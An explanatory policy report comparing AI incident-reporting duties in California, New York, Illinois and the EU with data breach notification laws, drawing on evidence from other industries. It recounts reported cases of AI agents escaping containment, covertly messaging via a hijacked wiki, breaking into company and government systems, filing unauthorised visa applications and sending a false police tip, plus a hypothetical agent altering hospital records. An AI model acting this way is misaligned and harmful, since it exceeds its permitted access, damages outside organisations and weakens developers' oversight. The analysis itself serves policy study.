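According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Still, OpenAI had told the EU about an event that California officials thought it did not have to report. The EU's broader definition and the prospect of fines, which the Commission could impose from 2 August, may have encouraged the company to notify the EU. But OpenAI was about to announce the incident anyway, so its notification is weak evidence that the law changed its behaviour.

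### The other incidents

In May, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Reuters revealed this on 4 September. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) cites Reuters' finding that the company's leaders had known for weeks before saying anything publicly. None of the EU's listed harms obviously occurred. Hennis suggests that OpenAI may have filed a report anyway because it had just promised more disclosure and because, under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

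Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that a report had arrived, and The Next Web also attributes a confirmation to him. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI did not report it. The confirmation from a named official seems more reliable. The Commission hasn't disclosed when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay" or only after Reuters started asking questions.

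Euractiv's main story concerned RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. The Commission said it had received no formal report. OpenAI had nothing to report if its version is right. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attempt may not have caused any of the harms that the Act lists.

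OpenAI also found that an agent had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The EU Code addresses this kind of delay by accepting an incomplete initial report, but none of the American state acts would have required OpenAI to tell the organisation whose system its agent had entered.

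Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly but found no attempt at concealment. California's only reporting trigger that does not require harm depends on deception, so an open break-in is less likely to be reportable than a much smaller offence that the model hides.

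In October, Anthropic disclosed 20 visa applications dating from May and August. Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself told the government about them and that officials processed none of the applications. The model had gone beyond its task without hurting anyone or, apparently, deceiving its developer, so neither the state acts nor the EU's definition covers the episode. Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a "control incident" under the new federal guidance, which is voluntary. The same is true of the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July.

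The last column covers only California's act and EU law, because the New York and Illinois acts weren't in force. "Arguably" means the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches might apply if the company had signed the Code and the incident came within the Act.

| Incident | Who made it public or told those affected | How long after | Did an AI law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 and 8 days after the attack ended | EU: probably. California: probably not |
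| OpenAI: German wiki | Reuters | About 4 months | Probably not |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | Independent researchers | About 4 months | Probably not; the facts are disputed |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI told the government | A month after discovery | EU: doubtful. California: no |
| Google: three companies | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry | Nearly 2 months | EU: arguably. California: probably not |
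| Meta: one company | Meta confirmed it in August | Delay not established here | EU: arguably. California: probably not |
| Anthropic: four break-ins | Anthropic, from 30 July to 9 September | Varied by case | EU: arguably. California: probably not |
| Anthropic: visa forms | Anthropic | Up to 5 months | No |
| Anthropic: false police tip | Anthropic | Over 2 months | No |

Fischer and Presta similarly write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the American state laws. The long delays had different causes. Anthropic was unaware of the police tip for most of the delay, while OpenAI knew about the Medicare case and waited. A 72-hour deadline would have brought OpenAI's report almost a month sooner if any law had applied.

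### The incidents nobody knows about

These cases can't show how often AI agents escape or attack outsiders. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had had none. By the end of September, both Google and Meta had confirmed break-ins, so their silence in July had not been a sign of better safety.

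The public list is also much shorter than the lists inside the companies. By late July, METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI developers, according to The Decoder, though many may have been minor. OpenAI disclosed more of its own cases in September when it announced a new internal system for faster reporting. Nobody knows what share of incidents becomes public. Ten known incidents would imply about 20 in total if the share is half, or about 100 if it is a tenth.

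Readers also cannot use the list to rank companies. OpenAI has the most entries, which could mean that its agents are more dangerous, that it runs more tests, or that reporters and researchers have looked at it more closely. A company with poor monitoring might have no entries because it never noticed its incidents.

The known cases are also a skewed sample, because nearly all of them involved somebody else's website or servers, where an outsider could find traces. When a model misleads its developer entirely within the company's own systems, there is no outside victim to complain, and outside researchers can't find the evidence. California's deception clause was written for this kind of event, which the public is least likely to hear about.

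Even if a company complied, the public would see few signs of it, because the secrecy rule in SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers both incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments. OpenAI may or may not have warned the state months earlier that agents under test could escape. If the emergency office's first annual summary contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether companies had none or decided privately that theirs didn't count.

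## How do these duties differ from data breach notification?

Data breach laws require a company to notify a regulator, the people affected, or both when an outsider gains access to personal information it holds. California's law took effect in 2003, and the other 49 states have since passed their own. Some early advocates of AI incident reporting used these laws as a model. A 2023 online post by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues included Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that governments require AI incident reports modeled on aviation or data breach reports. Muehlhauser expected a regulator to keep many of the reports confidential. California, New York and Illinois later enacted roughly this system, without the requirement to notify victims that is the main feature of most American breach laws.

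### The breach rules

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company in charge of the data (the controller) must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, and must give reasons if it takes longer (*Article 33 Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*). It can supply missing details in phases. It doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk, but it must keep a record of every breach so that the authority can check its decision.

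Thomas Helbing's legal guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that the GDPR counts the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data as a breach, as well as its theft. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 requires the company to tell them as well, without undue delay.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing these rules. Companies would have 96 hours to notify the authority, and would have to do so only if a breach was likely to create a high risk, which is now the threshold for telling individuals. The higher threshold would matter more than the extra day, because companies would no longer have to report many of the breaches they report now. The Commission also proposed a single online portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, for reports under the GDPR and several other laws. The portal would not cover the AI Act, so a developer would still have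 to report an AI incident separately.

California's breach law covers a shorter list of information. GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reproduces the current text, in force since 1 January 2026. The law covers a person's name combined with information such as a passport number, medical information or genetic data, and a username with its password. Encrypted data counts only if the intruder probably got the key too. The law has no further test of whether the breach is likely to hurt anyone, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California* notes.

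The company has 30 calendar days from discovery to tell the affected residents. It can take longer if the police ask it to wait, or if it needs time to work out the scope of the breach and restore its systems. The second exception is broad enough to excuse many ordinary delays. If the company notifies more than 500 Californians, it must also send the attorney general a sample notice within 15 days of notifying them. Before 2026 the law required notice only "in the most expedient time possible". Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements* counts thirty other states with a comparable standard and five with a 30-day deadline.

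For the benefit of investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires a listed company to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and the company must decide this without unreasonable delay. The rule covers any information on the company's systems, so a stolen trade secret can count as well as a stolen customer list. The US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

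NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, aims to keep services such as hospitals, power grids and cloud computing running safely, and it applies whether or not personal data leaks. Under Article 23, a company that has a significant incident must send the national cybersecurity authority or response team an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning can be very short, since the company mainly has to say whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. For cloud providers and some other digital companies, a 2024 Commission regulation treats the theft of the company's own trade secrets as a significant incident.

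The United States has planned a similar reporting duty since 2022, when Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Covered organisations would have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But the duty depends on a final rule that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has not yet issued. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline, and that the rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

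CISA estimated that the rule it proposed in 2024 could cover 316,000 entities by 2033 at a total cost of about $1.4 billion, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. That is roughly $4,400 per entity. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope and better alignment with other federal rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that "a lot of attention" went into that alignment, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

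### Two thefts on one Monday

Suppose Larkfield is listed on an American stock exchange, has its European headquarters in Dublin and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. At 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, its security team confirms that a criminal group copied an unencrypted database and the full set of weights for Larkfield's newest model over the weekend. The database contains the names and passport numbers of 200,000 people, including 40,000 in California and many in the EU. Some of those records belong to a Los Angeles bank that uses Larkfield's chatbot. Nobody has been hurt. At 17:00 the board decides that both thefts are material to investors.

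| Deadline | For the customer records | For the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, immediately | Tell the bank about its records | Nothing |
| Tuesday 2 March, 9:00 | NIS2 early warning, if Larkfield counts as a cloud provider and the theft as significant | NIS2 early warning, on the same condition about Larkfield, because the weights are a trade secret |
| Thursday 4 March, 9:00 | GDPR notice to the Irish Data Protection Commission; fuller NIS2 notification; CIRCIA report, if the rule is in force and covers Larkfield | Fuller NIS2 notification; CIRCIA report, on the same conditions. Nothing to New York or Illinois |
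| Friday 5 March | Public SEC filing | Public SEC filing |
| Saturday 6 March | Nothing | Report to the EU AI Office under the Code |
| Tuesday 16 March | Nothing | Nothing. California's 15 days for AI incidents would end here |
| Wednesday 31 March | Notices to 40,000 Californians | Nothing |
| Sunday 4 April | Final NIS2 report | Final NIS2 report |
| Thursday 15 April | Sample notice to California's attorney general, if the letters went out on 31 March | Nothing |

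Larkfield must also tell the affected Europeans without undue delay, because passport numbers in the hands of criminals probably create a high risk. Other states have their own deadlines for their residents.

The state offices that receive AI incident reports would not receive one for this theft, because California, New York and Illinois require companies to report stolen weights only after a death or injury. California officials could learn of the theft on Friday from Larkfield's filing to its shareholders.

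Larkfield has to make that filing only because it is a listed company. If it were a private company with no business in Europe, 40,000 Californians would still get letters about their passport numbers, but under the rules now in force Larkfield probably wouldn't have to tell any government that criminals had one of the world's most capable models. The letters would need only a general description of the breach, so they wouldn't have to mention the model's weights either.

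CIRCIA could close much of this gap, although Congress didn't write it with AI in mind. The proposed rule would probably cover a technology company of Larkfield's size, and it counts a substantial loss of confidentiality on the company's systems as an incident. A theft of weights seems to qualify whether or not anyone gets hurt. The report would go to CISA, which doesn't specialise in AI but could at least warn other developers about how the thieves got in. Much of this depends on how far the White House has narrowed the rule.

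The state duty can also arise late. Suppose the thieves use the model to attack a clinic, a patient is injured, and Larkfield confirms the connection at noon on 12 April. The theft has now resulted in bodily injury, so Larkfield must report it in New York by noon on 15 April and in California by 27 April, eight weeks after it discovered the theft. Warning hospitals would have been the state's first useful step, but by then a warning would do little to help that clinic.

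The theft of the weights might in itself be a personal data breach under the GDPR, if the thieves could extract real people's details from the model. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. Larkfield would have to find out how much personal data its model had memorised, and it might not be able to do that within 72 hours.

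### Facts that engineers can check

Companies can apply California's breach law mostly by reading logs. An engineer can usually find out whether the intruder copied a particular table, whether the table pairs names with passport numbers, whether it was encrypted, and whether the key was on the same server. Two engineers with the same logs would normally reach the same answer. Some logs may be missing, so the law also covers data that a company "reasonably" believes an intruder acquired, but the engineers still know which facts to look for.

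"Loss of control" has no such checklist. Suppose somebody asks Larkfield's agent to install a software package, the usual server is down, and the agent fetches the package from one that nobody mentioned. Engineers might disagree about whether that was initiative or a loss of control. Under the state acts, this vagueness matters only once somebody has been hurt, and an injury is much easier to establish than a loss of control.

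The clause on deceptive models is harder to apply, because a developer must decide whether the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". An engineer might estimate that an episode raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. A colleague could accept both numbers and still disagree with the engineer about whether the increase is material, since the risk has doubled but is still tiny. More logs wouldn't settle that disagreement. The estimates would also be close to guesswork, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened.

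Breach rules also require judgement. Under the GDPR a company has to assess risk, and the SEC's materiality test depends entirely on judgement, so California's deception clause is closer to the SEC rule than to the state's own breach law. But courts have spent decades interpreting what "material" means to investors, and investors can sue a company that misleads them. The deception clause has been in force for less than a year, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

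The GDPR also handles doubt better than California's AI act does. Under the GDPR, a company that can't tell whether a breach is risky has to report it, because the exemption applies only if a risk is unlikely. California's duty applies only if a model's deception demonstrably increased catastrophic risk, so a developer that can't tell whether it did doesn't have to report it. If a company wrongly decides not to report a breach, the authority can ask for the record the GDPR requires it to keep. California doesn't require developers to record the incidents they decide not to report.

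None of this explains the treatment of stolen weights. Developers can often tell from logs whether somebody copied a file of weights, just as they could with a customer database. Legislators could have made the copying itself trigger the duty, as an early draft of SB 53 did. The injury condition makes the duty depend on what a thief does later, probably out of the developer's sight. New York's first version instead covered theft, escape or accidental release of weights if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That version would have covered the theft from Larkfield in March, though Larkfield's lawyers could have argued about the evidence.

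Lists of definite triggers go out of date. Legislators have added genetic data and records from licence-plate readers to California's list of personal information over the years, but it still doesn't mention chatbot conversations. If a thief publishes thousands of them under the users' real names, one describing an illness is probably covered as medical information, but one about a failing marriage isn't. The GDPR covers both. A list of AI incidents would go out of date faster, so a good statute would probably need both a list and a general clause for whatever the list misses.

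### Who finds out, and what silence costs

| | GDPR | California breach law | State AI acts | EU duty for systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Loss, alteration or exposure of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Unauthorised acquisition of listed personal data | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Listed serious harms; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
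| Clock | 72 hours | 30 days, with exceptions | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Data protection authority | Affected residents; attorney general if more than 500 | State office; in Illinois also the attorney general | AI Office |
| Notice to victims | If the risk is high | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Publicity | Not routine | Sample notices are public | Confidential; anonymous yearly summary | Not routine |
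| Maximum penalty | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No fixed fine in the breach law | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, for damage suffered | Yes, by injured customers | New York's act creates no right to sue; only the attorney general can seek California's penalty | The AI Act creates no claim for damages |

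Breach notices go to victims because victims can protect themselves, for example by changing a password or freezing a credit file. California prescribes the notice's headings, from "What Happened?" to "What You Can Do", and if the company was at fault for a leak of passport or Social Security numbers, any identity theft service it offers must be free for at least a year. Nobody can take comparable steps against stolen model weights, since the future victims could be anyone, so it makes sense to report such a theft to a government and not to the public at large.

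The argument doesn't work for a break-in by an AI agent, because the victim is a particular company that can revoke stolen passwords and look for altered files once it knows. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal, which delayed this kind of response.

California's public records law also treats the two kinds of document in opposite ways. The breach statute places sample notices outside the usual exemption for law enforcement files, and the attorney general posts them online, where anyone can look up which companies have lost data. The AI act specifically exempts incident reports from disclosure. KQED noted in July that nothing like California's breach disclosure rule applied to AI companies whose models had escaped. Some of the difference is justified, because a breach notice lists types of data and gives criminals little help, while an honest account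 of how a model got past a safeguard could help somebody repeat it. That risk is a reason to withhold the method, but it hardly justifies withholding the company's name and the date.

The maximum fines also differ. Larkfield could be fined up to 2% of its $2 billion revenue, or $40 million, for missing the GDPR deadline, which is forty times California's maximum for an unreported AI incident.

The duties also differ in the private lawsuits that can follow. California's consumer privacy law lets people claim between $100 and $750 each, before adjustment for inflation, if a company's poor security led to the theft of certain personal data. They don't have to prove a financial loss. For Larkfield's 40,000 Californians, the total would be between $4 million and $30 million. Under the New York State Senate's text, the AI act creates no private right of action. A patient injured by Larkfield's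 agent could still sue for negligence under ordinary law, but would first have to find out that an AI agent was involved, and the confidential report wouldn't help.

### When one event falls under both kinds of law

Both kinds of law can apply when an AI agent breaks into another organisation and reaches personal data. In the hospital accident, Larkfield's agent altered a medication schedule. Under the GDPR that would be a personal data breach even if the agent copied nothing, because unauthorised alteration counts. If the hospital were in Lyon, it would have 72 hours to notify the French authority, and the risk from a wrong dose is surely high enough that it would have to tell the patient too.

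If the hospital were in California, the state's breach law would apply only if somebody had *acquired* the data. An agent that changed the schedule and left might not have triggered it, although the hospital would have other duties under health law. If the agent had copied patients' names and prescriptions to Larkfield's servers, the law would almost certainly apply, with Larkfield as the unauthorised person. (The statute has an exemption for good-faith acquisition by "an employee or agent" of the business, but it means somebody acting for the hospital, and Larkfield's software is an agent only in the computing sense.)

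The organisation that holds the data reports a data breach, while the developer reports an AI incident. KQED wrote in July that it was still unclear whether OpenAI's agents had taken customer or partner data from Hugging Face. If they had taken data that a breach law covers, Hugging Face would have had to notify regulators or customers, even though OpenAI's agents had caused the breach. Whether OpenAI had to report the incident depended on the AI laws.

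A developer can't report an AI incident until it has connected the damage to its own model, whereas a breached company can report without knowing who attacked it, as Hugging Face did when it announced its break-in. According to Mascellino, victims use CISA's revised form to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and the form describes the attacker's behaviour in the terms of a standard catalogue. A victim could fill it in correctly and never learn that the attacker was an AI. Breach reports may therefore arrive before AI incident reports in many cases. An official who received both could match them up, but the AI laws and the breach laws mostly send them to different offices.

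The developer may also know about a breach when the victim doesn't. The hospital's 72 hours start when the hospital becomes aware of the breach. If Larkfield finds the break-in in its own logs and tells only the AI Office, the hospital's deadline may not have started, and the GDPR's notification article doesn't clearly require an intruder to report a breach at another organisation.

Larkfield would have to notify the hospital if it were the hospital's supplier. Under the GDPR, a company that processes data on a hospital's behalf must tell the hospital about a breach without undue delay. California's law requires it to do so immediately, and Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) explains that the owner of the data then has 30 days to notify the people concerned. But a company that doesn't work for the hospital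 may have no duty to report that its agent has rewritten the hospital's patient records.

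## Does mandatory reporting make anything safer?

It is too early to tell whether mandatory reporting makes frontier AI safer. The reporting duties in California and the EU are recent, California's first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027, and the EU publishes no regular count of the reports it receives.

Known incidents are so few that more data may not soon show whether mandatory reporting makes AI safer. Suppose there are ten incidents a year and a law prevents 6% of them, roughly the effect that the best-known study of data breach laws found. The law would prevent less than one incident a year, while chance could easily move the total from ten to seven or thirteen. For now, the evidence has to come from fields with longer records.

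### Breach laws and identity theft

American states adopted breach notification laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) makes this comparison for 2002 to 2009 and concludes that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

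Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, illustrates it with two states. Between 2006 and 2007, reports of identity theft in Colorado, which had adopted a law, fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people. In New Mexico, which had no law, they rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's path, the law's effect was

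(89 − 92.5) − (87.5 − 83) = −8 reports per 100,000 people.

Everything depends on that "if". With only two states, a single gang of fraudsters in New Mexico could produce the same result. Romanosky and colleagues therefore used all fifty states and sixteen half-year periods, which gave them 800 observations. In a working-paper version, they estimated

log(reports) = β × law + controls + state effect + period effect + error,

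where "law" is 1 once a state's law is in force and 0 before that. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the period effect removes nationwide swings. They also checked whether states with more identity theft had passed laws sooner, which could have distorted the comparison, and found no sign of it.

The working paper estimates a reduction of 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%), or about 13,600 fewer reports in an average year. An earlier version, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

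The percentage is also easy to misread because the regression counts all reported identity theft, including theft that began with a lost wallet. The published abstract attributes at most 35% of known cases to corporate breaches. If the laws cut the total by 6.1% and affected only that 35%, they prevented about 17% of breach-related identity theft. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) cites a survey that puts the share at 11%, which would mean the laws prevented more than half of breach-related theft. That is hard to believe, unless people who froze their credit after a breach notice also protected themselves against other thieves.

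Bisogni and Asghari studied a later period, 2005 to 2017, and found a smaller effect. They estimate that adopting a law reduced identity theft by 2.5%, give or take three percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. One explanation they offer is that large companies had already changed their practices nationwide to comply with the early laws. By 2008, 84% of American firms were in states with breach laws, so laws passed after that had less left to change.

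This problem would be worse for AI. The three state acts cover the same few developers, and each developer's models run everywhere. If California's act led Larkfield to monitor its agents more closely, people in Texas would benefit too, and researchers would have no unaffected state to compare with California.

### Which provisions seem to matter

Kesari studied individual provisions using about twenty years of reports to the Federal Trade Commission. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built an artificial comparison state by weighting states without the provision so that their combined earlier figures resembled the real state's. The provision's effect is the gap that opens between the two afterwards. The last column of the table shows the average mismatch between the two before the provision took effect, so lower values mean a closer match.

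| Provision | Change in identity theft reports | Mismatch beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach notification law | −5.6% | 0.113 |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% | 0.073 |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% | 0.021 |
| A fixed time limit | −9.3% | 0.459 |
| Notice when encrypted data can be decoded, for example with a stolen key | −11.5% | 0.030 |
| A right for consumers to sue | −3.4% | 0.026 |
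| Notice even if the company judges the risk to be low | +4.9% | 0.011 |

The result for state regulators is the most relevant to AI, because reports under the state AI acts go to officials, not victims. According to Kesari, an older study by Sullivan and Maniff, which used a different method, also found that notifying regulators reduced identity theft. But every state in the comparison also made companies notify their customers. Nobody has tested the effect of reporting only to a regulator, and Kesari can't explain why notifying regulators helps.

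The evidence on deadlines is much weaker than the 9.3% suggests. Kesari writes that an excellent match beforehand is "absolutely necessary for inference", but the time-limit estimate has by far the worst match in the table. Sullivan and Maniff found the opposite effect. Most of the limits were 45, 60 or 90 days, so the study provides little evidence on whether New York's 72 hours will work better than California's 15 days.

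The increase in the last row is surprising. If companies must send notices even about harmless breaches, people might learn to ignore them, or the notices might prompt more people to report identity theft. Kesari finds little support for the second explanation. The result is a reason to avoid sending consumers too many letters, but it is a weak argument against reporting near misses to an expert office, which can hire more staff or sort its reports by severity.

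Other researchers doubt that the laws work at all. Vaaler (2023) suggests in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* that companies have weak incentives to invest in security and may prefer to accept the risk and buy insurance. Kesari reports that a study Vaaler co-wrote found no fall in either reported breaches or identity theft. The finding on breaches is hard to interpret because notification laws make companies disclose breaches they would once have kept quiet, so the number of reported breaches might not fall even if security improved.

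### Ignored letters and loyal customers

Breach notices are supposed to help recipients protect themselves and to encourage companies to spend more on security so that they don't have to send one.

Many recipients of breach notices do nothing. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people offered free credit monitoring took it. The working paper also finds a drop in identity theft about a year after a law takes effect, but no clear effect at six or eighteen months. It suggests that people pay attention to the notices for a while and then stop, which is plausible, but the study didn't measure attention.

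Companies may also have less to fear from their customers than legislators assumed. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that thieves had stolen payment card details from the American retailer Home Depot, which later put the number at 56 million cards. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) used 20 weeks of one bank's debit card records to compare 188 Home Depot stores that had a branch of the chain's main rival within three miles with 114 that didn't. The paper's reasoning was that angry customers could leave only if they had somewhere else to go, but the stores with a rival nearby did no worse than the others.

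The result is less conclusive than the paper's title. The estimated effect on sales is close to zero, but the standard error is about 9%, so the data can't rule out a fall of 15%. The figures for customer visits are more precise and make a fall of more than about 6% unlikely. The design would also miss any loss that hit all the stores equally. Hydari and colleagues describe an earlier study of another retailer in which affected customers spent less for a time, though some only switched to another of the company's sales channels.

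Neither mechanism can work through the confidential reports that the state AI acts require. If the acts change what developers do, it will probably be because companies fear officials' reactions or have to find out what happened in order to write a report. The Home Depot study is therefore a reason to expect little from publicity alone, but it doesn't show that confidential reports fail. Even for publicity, the comparison is loose, because a hospital choosing an AI supplier may care more about the supplier's safety record than a shopper buying paint cares about the store's.

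### What a rising count means

A reporting law changes the statistics that people would use to judge it. Bisogni and Asghari estimate that the number of known breaches in a state rises by 28%, give or take 12 points, if companies must notify the attorney general and the attorney general publishes the notices. The most likely reason is that the public hears about more of the breaches, since publishing a notice can't cause a breach. Where notices weren't published, adopting a law raised the number by about 11%, but the margin of error includes zero.

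The number of AI incidents reported in California could rise for the same reason. If the 2027 summary contained two incidents and the 2028 summary contained six, AI might have become more dangerous, or companies might have become better at noticing incidents or more willing to report them. Readers won't be able to tell which from the summaries unless the office also collects information about how companies look for incidents.

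The United States already requires incident reports for one kind of deployed AI, driving systems in cars. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. The order applies if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days and ended the requirement to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car needed towing.

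NHTSA's first release of data, in June 2022, covered about ten months. It listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving automated driving systems. These counts can't show which company's cars are safest, because they don't include the distance driven with each system on. A company with 10 crashes in a million miles has ten times the crash rate of a company with 100 crashes in 100 million miles.

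The companies also differ in how many crashes they learn about. Many Teslas send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while some other carmakers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains, so better monitoring can make a company look worse. Even Tesla misses many crashes. NHTSA found in 2024 that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which a device such as an airbag had fired, and that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes.

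*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) mentions more than 736 reported crashes linked to Autopilot and says that such incidents increased significantly between 2019 and 2023. NHTSA's crash-reporting order took effect halfway through that period, so part of the increase probably came from the reporting requirement. The order applied nationwide from the start, so there are no states without it to use as a comparison for whether it prevented any crashes.

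Mandatory reporting has at least let the regulator penalize a company for leaving out important facts. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her. Cruise's early reports under the order left out the dragging, and in 2024 NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

Car crashes are much easier to count than AI incidents because a crash leaves a damaged vehicle and often a police report. Mileage is also an obvious measure of how much cars are used. For AI agents, a regulator would have to choose between hours of operation, completed tasks and some other measure, and California's form does not collect any of them.

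Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers' mandatory reports make up 90% of those in the agency's central database. Without the mandate, the regulator would probably know far less about these incidents.

Many of the reports, however, are not much use for understanding AI. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI and judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108. Another 148, about a third, didn't contain enough information to tell. The database was designed for devices in general, and a reporter can describe a wrong reading without knowing whether the software or a loose cable caused it.

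California's AI reports will at least come from the company that built the model. But the state's form has no question about the cause, so officials could easily end up with the same problem.

### Nine industries with longer records

Wei and Heim take a broader approach. They examine reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care, and describe each system along seven dimensions. California's act fits into the scheme like this:

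| Dimension | Options | California's AI act |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies to account | Some of both |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, staff, users, victims, outsiders or governments | Developers must report to a state office; the public may |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the risk got | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm, plus some deception without harm |
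| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | State review and an anonymised yearly summary |

The case studies are good evidence about how reporting systems fail, but they can't show that reporting reduces accidents. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-developed reporting, so they have no similar industries without it for comparison. Many of those industries also have licensing, inspections and large damages awards, any of which could explain a good safety record.

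Most of the incidents that people could learn from cause no harm. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm and fewer than 1% had caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a law that requires reports only after someone is harmed will miss nearly all the warnings. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, though, and a raw count of near misses might mean very little, because a model can repeat a harmless error thousands of times in an afternoon.

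Companies also exploit vague definitions. When NHTSA's rules were unclear about which safety-defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that any defect existed or replied in confusing language. One later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified. California's deception clause gives a developer at least as much room to decide that it has nothing to report.

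*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, argues for reporting harmful AI events but warns that broad or ambiguous duties can discourage participation or overwhelm officials with inconsistent data. Voluntary reporting doesn't solve these problems. In American health care, according to Dixon and Frase, it missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

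Governments also tend to receive the fewest reports. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. In AI, the equivalent of the shop is a business that builds a service on another company's model. The state acts rarely cover such businesses, so a problem their customers notice may never reach the developer or the state.

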